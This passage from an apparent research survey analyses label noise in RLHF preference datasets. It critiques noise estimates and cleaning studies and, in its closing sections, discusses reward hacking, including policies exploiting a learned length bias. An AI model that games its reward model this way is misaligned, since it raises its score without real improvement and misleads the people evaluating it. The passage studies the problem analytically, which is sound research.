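| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
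| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these shares estimated noise ratios and describe the highest as severe corruption. Cleanlab's method, confident learning, doesn't support that reading here. With two classes, it usually works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label from the item. Do this in rounds, so that each item gets a prediction from a classifier that hasn't seen its label.
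2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the items labelled with it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count an item as probably mislabelled if the predicted probability of the other class reaches that class's threshold. Count it as probably correct if its own class reaches its threshold. Leave out items that reach neither.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, and flag that many items, starting with those where the classifier most strongly contradicts the label.

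This works well when the item alone shows which label is correct, as with a photo of a cat labelled "dog". Pan and colleagues train reward models on single responses, and the 321,600 items for HH-RLHF are exactly twice its 160,800 pairs, so each item is almost certainly one response labelled chosen or rejected. But "chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair. A mediocre answer is correctly labelled chosen when paired with a terrible one and rejected when paired with a good one, and a classifier given only the mediocre answer has no information about the other response.

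A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every label is right, that each pair consists of two random responses, and that the classifier can rank all responses perfectly. A response that beats a share $q$ of the others then has probability $q$ of being chosen. Among chosen responses, $q$ averages 2/3, so 2/3 is the threshold for "chosen", and by symmetry it is also the threshold for "rejected". One ninth of the chosen responses are in the bottom third, where the classifier is confident that they were rejected, and five ninths are in the top third. The estimated share of wrong labels is

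$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 5/9} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 17\%,$$

even though no label is wrong.

Results on real data will be worse than this. Both responses in an HH-RLHF pair answer the same message, so they are often about equally good, which makes it hard to tell from one response alone whether it was chosen. If a classifier can't predict the labels at all, Cleanlab flags about half of them. SHP's 47.77% is close to that limit, so it may reflect little more than the difficulty of telling from a single response whether voters preferred it to another. Some of the 38.97% flagged in HH-RLHF are presumably wrong labels, but the method can't distinguish them from correct labels that depend on the other response.

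The low figures have a different problem. Pan and colleagues labeled each response in three datasets by whether its score was above the dataset's median, using helpfulness for HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall score for UltraFeedback and severity of harm for PKU-SafeRLHF. These labels don't depend on another response, so a classifier can predict them much more easily.

A predictable label can still be wrong. Like the reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the classifier learns any consistent mistake, such as scoring long answers too high. Reversing all the labels, so that every bad response counted as good, wouldn't change the share that Cleanlab flags. Cleanlab can still catch isolated mistakes, such as the bad responses with a score of 10 that Argilla found.

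The median split also hides the order within a pair. If the median is 7 and GPT-4 scores two responses 8 and 9, both get the same label, so GPT-4 could have ranked them in the wrong order without affecting the 6.09%. In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues treat these labels as correct, then deliberately flip some to test how well their method works with wrong labels.

### Reading the figures side by side

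| Figure for UltraFeedback | What disagrees with what | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% of prompts (Argilla) | GPT-4's scores and its own critiques | Plain scoring errors of one kind; other kinds would add to it |
| 6.09% of responses (Pan and colleagues) | A classifier's prediction and GPT-4's high or low score | How predictable the scores are |
| 25–27% of pairs (Djuhera and colleagues; *Helpful or Safe?*) | General-purpose reward models and the labels | Wrong labels, ambiguous pairs and reward-model errors combined |
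| 31.4% or 40.3% of comparisons (Cui and colleagues) | Students and GPT-4, with ties allowed | How far GPT-4's judgements match people's, mostly on other data |

Only the third row measures the order of the responses in UltraFeedback's own pairs, so it is the one comparable to the figures near 25% for HH-RLHF. On that measure the two datasets look about equally noisy, whereas on Cleanlab's, HH-RLHF looks more than six times as noisy as UltraFeedback. The estimates for the HelpSteer datasets differ in a similar way. Cleanlab flagged under 4% of the responses in the original HelpSteer, while FsfairX disagreed with the order of 20% to 30% of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

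## What the noise does to reward models and to reward hacking

Wrong labels affect a reward model both when it trains on them and when researchers test it on them. The effect on testing is simpler, but it makes most of the training results harder to interpret.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it scores the chosen response higher on held-out pairs. Suppose it picks the better response on a share $a$ of pairs, and a share $\eta$ of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

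$$m = a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta.$$

If 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right on 85% of pairs scores 67.5%, and a perfect model scores 75%.

Cleaning the test labels can raise a model's score without changing the model. Yeh and colleagues made a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, by flipping the labels that all eight of their reward models disagreed with and dropping the harmlessness pairs where only one to three agreed with the label. A model trained with DPO on the original data predicted 72% of the labels in the original test set, and one trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% of the labels in the HH-Clean test set. But the cleaning flips about 7% of labels and drops about 8% of pairs. If the original model had disagreed with every flipped label and been right on half of the dropped pairs, the same cleaning of its test set would have raised its score to nearly 82%. That is the extreme case,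 but it makes the 11-point rise weak evidence of a better model.

The formula also assumes that the model doesn't share the annotators' mistakes. If it does, those mistakes count as correct answers. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on HH-RLHF using the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs where the two agreed. The models trained on uncorrected labels did best on the original labels, while those trained on corrected labels were steadier on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first group had overfitted to noise. That is plausible, but it assumes that GPT-4's labels are more reliable than the annotators'.

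### Random flips and errors with a pattern

Suppose that careful judges would pick response A with probability $p$, but each label has a probability $\eta$ of coming out reversed, whatever the responses are like. The probability that the label favours A is then

$$p' = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = (1-2\eta)p + \eta.$$

With $\eta$ at 25%, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.7, and the corresponding reward gap falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Even when every careful judge would pick A, $p'$ is only 0.75, a gap of 1.1.

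If each label is flipped at random with probability $\eta$, the expected share of labels favoring a given response changes from $p$ to $p'$, where $2p'-1 = (1-2\eta)(2p-1)$. The response with the majority therefore keeps it as long as $\eta$ is below 50%. But at 25% noise its margin is half as large, so detecting the margin with the same confidence takes at least four times as many labels.

Smaller reward gaps also make training change the policy less. If the penalty for diverging from the starting model stays the same, halving every reward gap has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling the penalty. With enough data, purely random label noise should therefore keep the policy closer to the starting model, which is nearly the opposite of reward hacking.

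Label errors that correlate with a feature of the response are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose annotators choose the longer response on a quarter of pairs without reading either one, and judge the rest carefully. If length is unrelated to quality, half of the choices based on length will be right by chance, so only 12.5% of all labels are wrong. But when two responses are equally good, the longer one now wins 62.5% of the time, and the reward model learns to give it about 0.5 extra points. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels would create no such bonus. The policy can then increase its reward by writing longer responses, and training the reward model on more data of the same kind makes it learn the bonus more reliably.

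OpenAI's 2020 work on Reddit summaries found a bias toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The model could have learned this bias even from correct labels, because longer summaries were often better.

### Adding noise on purpose

The cleanest way to measure the effect of noise is to add a known amount. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did this with HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with random levels, trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and tested it on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

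Replacing a label doesn't always reverse it. If the original label wasn't a tie, three of the seven levels favour the other response, three favour the same one, and one is a tie. The second column of the table follows from this split.

| Labels replaced | Labels actually reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
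| 75% | 32.1% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The 50% row is the most relevant to HH-RLHF because that setting reverses about a fifth of the labels. The reward model scored 8.6 points lower on RewardBench and 2.5 points lower on RM-Bench. That is a real loss, but the model still learned most of what it did from the clean labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% noise matches the baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench, where the score fell by 3.9 points. A change of that size may not mean much. In a second experiment, they moved labels up or down by one level, and the model scored 80.8% with three quarters of the labels moved but 84.6% with all of them moved. Scores on single categories vary even more. The model trained entirely on random labels got 66.8% on reasoning, while the model with half its labels intact got 61.9%.

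The second experiment moved every label by one level, which barely changed the averages. The paper describes this as evidence of robustness, but a one-level move can turn "slightly better" into a tie and never into "slightly worse". The experiment therefore tests whether annotators need to agree on how much better a response is, and has little bearing on wrong labels.

The 0% row also includes noise, because HelpSteer2 has wrong and ambiguous labels of its own. Afsharrad and colleagues ran these tests only with their own training method, which uses all seven levels, so a reward model trained on plain chosen-or-rejected labels might lose more.

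The table could overstate or understate the harm from 21% natural errors, because synthetic noise differs from them in two ways. Random replacement affects easy and hard pairs equally, whereas people presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, where a wrong label does less damage. But people's mistakes, unlike random replacements, often follow a pattern, which could make them more damaging.

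### Removing or flipping suspect labels

If wrong labels do harm, cleaning them up should help. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset, then scored the responses with a reward model that was not used for cleaning. The table gives the average scores for ten of the settings. Scores are comparable only within a column.

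| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Most of six reward models oppose the label: remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Most of six oppose it: flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| All six oppose it: remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six oppose it: flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
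| GPT-4o opposes it: remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o opposes it: flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Lowest reward gaps: remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Lowest reward gaps: flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest score on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, it also raised the score for all five base models and all eight training algorithms that Yeh and Li tried, making this the study's most robust result.

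Removing flagged pairs worked better than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 cases where Yeh and Li tried both. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the label doesn't help when both responses are useless, and some of the flagged labels were already right. The main exception was on HH-RLHF, where flipping worked better for labels that all six reward models opposed. This fits the explanation, because those labels are the most likely to be plain mistakes.

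Other results are harder to attribute to label noise. The majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, filtering by unanimous vote roughly halved the score, while filtering by majority vote raised it by a third. Wrong labels alone probably can't explain this, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts also worked well on HH-RLHF, although that method ignores the labels and discards over 95% of the data. Some of the benefit of "cleaning" must therefore come from better prompts.

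On UltraFeedback, only 3 of the 13 methods raised the average score, and none did when Yeh and Li rescored the responses with another reward model, QRM. In GPT-4o's comparisons, each cleaned version won or tied against the original at least 58% of the time, but because ties count as successes, two equally good models would also score above 50%. HH-Clean's "win-tie rate" of 77% also counts ties. GPT-4o judged 100 prompts, and the model trained on the original data won on 23 of them.

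Yeh and Li's results don't support their remark that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, which they say matches the known noise in datasets such as HH-RLHF. They tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs with two methods on four datasets. The average reward peaked at 20% or 30% in three of the eight comparisons, and the win-tie rate did so in five. Together that is 8 out of 16, which is what one would expect if the best share were random. One of the two methods also compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response, rather than looking for wrong labels.

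### Flipping a quarter of HH-RLHF

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the original HH-RLHF labels and flipped the 25% of labels it disagreed with. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses with those of the model before DPO. The win rate was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the flipped ones. With about 4,000 test prompts, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On OpenAI's summary data, where they flipped 20% of the labels, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

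Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping labels corrected more of them than it made wrong. That may be right for HH-RLHF, but Yeh and Li tested the nearest equivalent, flipping the pairs with the lowest reward gaps, and the score fell from 6.001 to 5.248. The evidence on flipping is therefore mixed, and the two studies are hard to compare because they used different base models and judges.

The rest of the study also uses the flipped labels as ground truth. In its main result, RLTHF, which starts from GPT-4o's labels and sends only 6% to 7% of pairs for human annotation, scores 58.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for full human annotation. But a reward model had corrected the "human" labels in that comparison, and RLTHF's simulated annotators take their answers from the same corrected set.

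Wang and colleagues also flipped the labels in the tenths of HH-RLHF with the lowest gaps. Reward models trained only on these tenths had done worse than chance on held-out labels before the flip, and did better than chance after it. This is almost no additional evidence that the labels were wrong, although Wang and colleagues take it as further confirmation. The training loss is symmetric, so reversing every label in a training set reverses the model's scores, and a model that was right 40% of the time will now be right about 60% of the time.

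### Who judges the cleaned model

When reward models choose which labels to keep and another reward model scores the result, the score may partly reflect preferences the models share. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train two models on a version of HH-RLHF cleaned by GPT-4, and the models' scores rose by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The scores came from Starling-34B, which belongs to a family of reward models trained on AI feedback and may well rate the same responses highly as GPT-4 does.

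There is some evidence against this worry. In Yeh and Li's study, GPT-4o both cleaned the data and judged the responses, yet on HH-RLHF the model trained without the pairs whose labels GPT-4o disagreed with won or tied only 49% of the time. Using the same model for both tasks evidently doesn't guarantee a favorable result. Djuhera and colleagues also found gains after dropping disputed pairs, and these are more convincing in this respect because they were measured on benchmarks rather than by a reward model.

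OpenAI, by contrast, found that filtering its summary data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the rest but still better to include, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

These findings are compatible with the gains on HH-RLHF. Dropping labels that are right 60% of the time loses information, because they are still right more often than wrong. Removing labels helps when most of them are wrong, but an annotator's low confidence doesn't identify those labels. A large negative reward gap seems to identify them better, since GPT-4 rarely agreed with labels that had one. OpenAI's closely supervised labellers may also have left fewer plain mistakes to remove.

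### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a policy raises its score from the reward model without getting better, or while getting worse. Measuring it takes two scores: the reward model's own, called the proxy, and an independent one, such as human judgement. Researchers follow both as the policy moves away from the starting model. They usually measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

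$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio in the penalty term. It is zero when the two models are identical. Hacking appears as a proxy score that keeps rising while the independent score falls.

In OpenAI's summarization work, researchers trained policies with penalties of different strengths and had people compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. But the researchers didn't vary the share of wrong labels, and they cite the reward model's limited size and narrow training data as reasons for its flaws.

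A direct test of label noise would train reward models on the same pairs with different shares of wrong labels, train a policy against each, and track both scores. Afsharrad and colleagues varied the noise but trained no policies. Wang and colleagues came closer by training policies on HH-RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They removed the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting model.

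Wang and colleagues trained two of their reward models on uncorrected labels. Late in training, the policies trained against these models moved away from the starting model rapidly and erratically. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, swung widely. For three other reward models, Wang and colleagues flipped or softened the suspect labels. The policies trained against those models diverged steadily, and their perplexity stayed fairly stable. One of the two uncorrected models used a modified training loss, but its policy was just as unstable, so the labels seem to matter more than the loss.

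This is evidence that noisy labels make training less stable, but it doesn't measure hacking. A policy can improve while moving far from its starting point, and Wang and colleagues report no independent score during training. When they had GPT-4 Turbo compare the finished models, the corrected labels helped clearly on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and less on ordinary requests, with about 100 prompts of each kind. Better final responses are consistent with less hacking, but they could also come from a reward model that was more accurate from the start.

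Liu and colleagues found something that looks more like hacking when they ran PPO with four reward models of about the same size. The policy trained with Beaver-7B received the highest rewards during training but performed worst, while the policy trained with Starling-7B received the lowest rewards and performed best. In human comparisons with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, the Beaver policy lost 25% of the time and the Starling policy 2%. But each reward model has its own scale, so scores from different models can't be compared. The four models also differ in much more than label noise, including their training data, so the experiment shows that the choice of reward model matters but doesn't show what wrong labels contribute.
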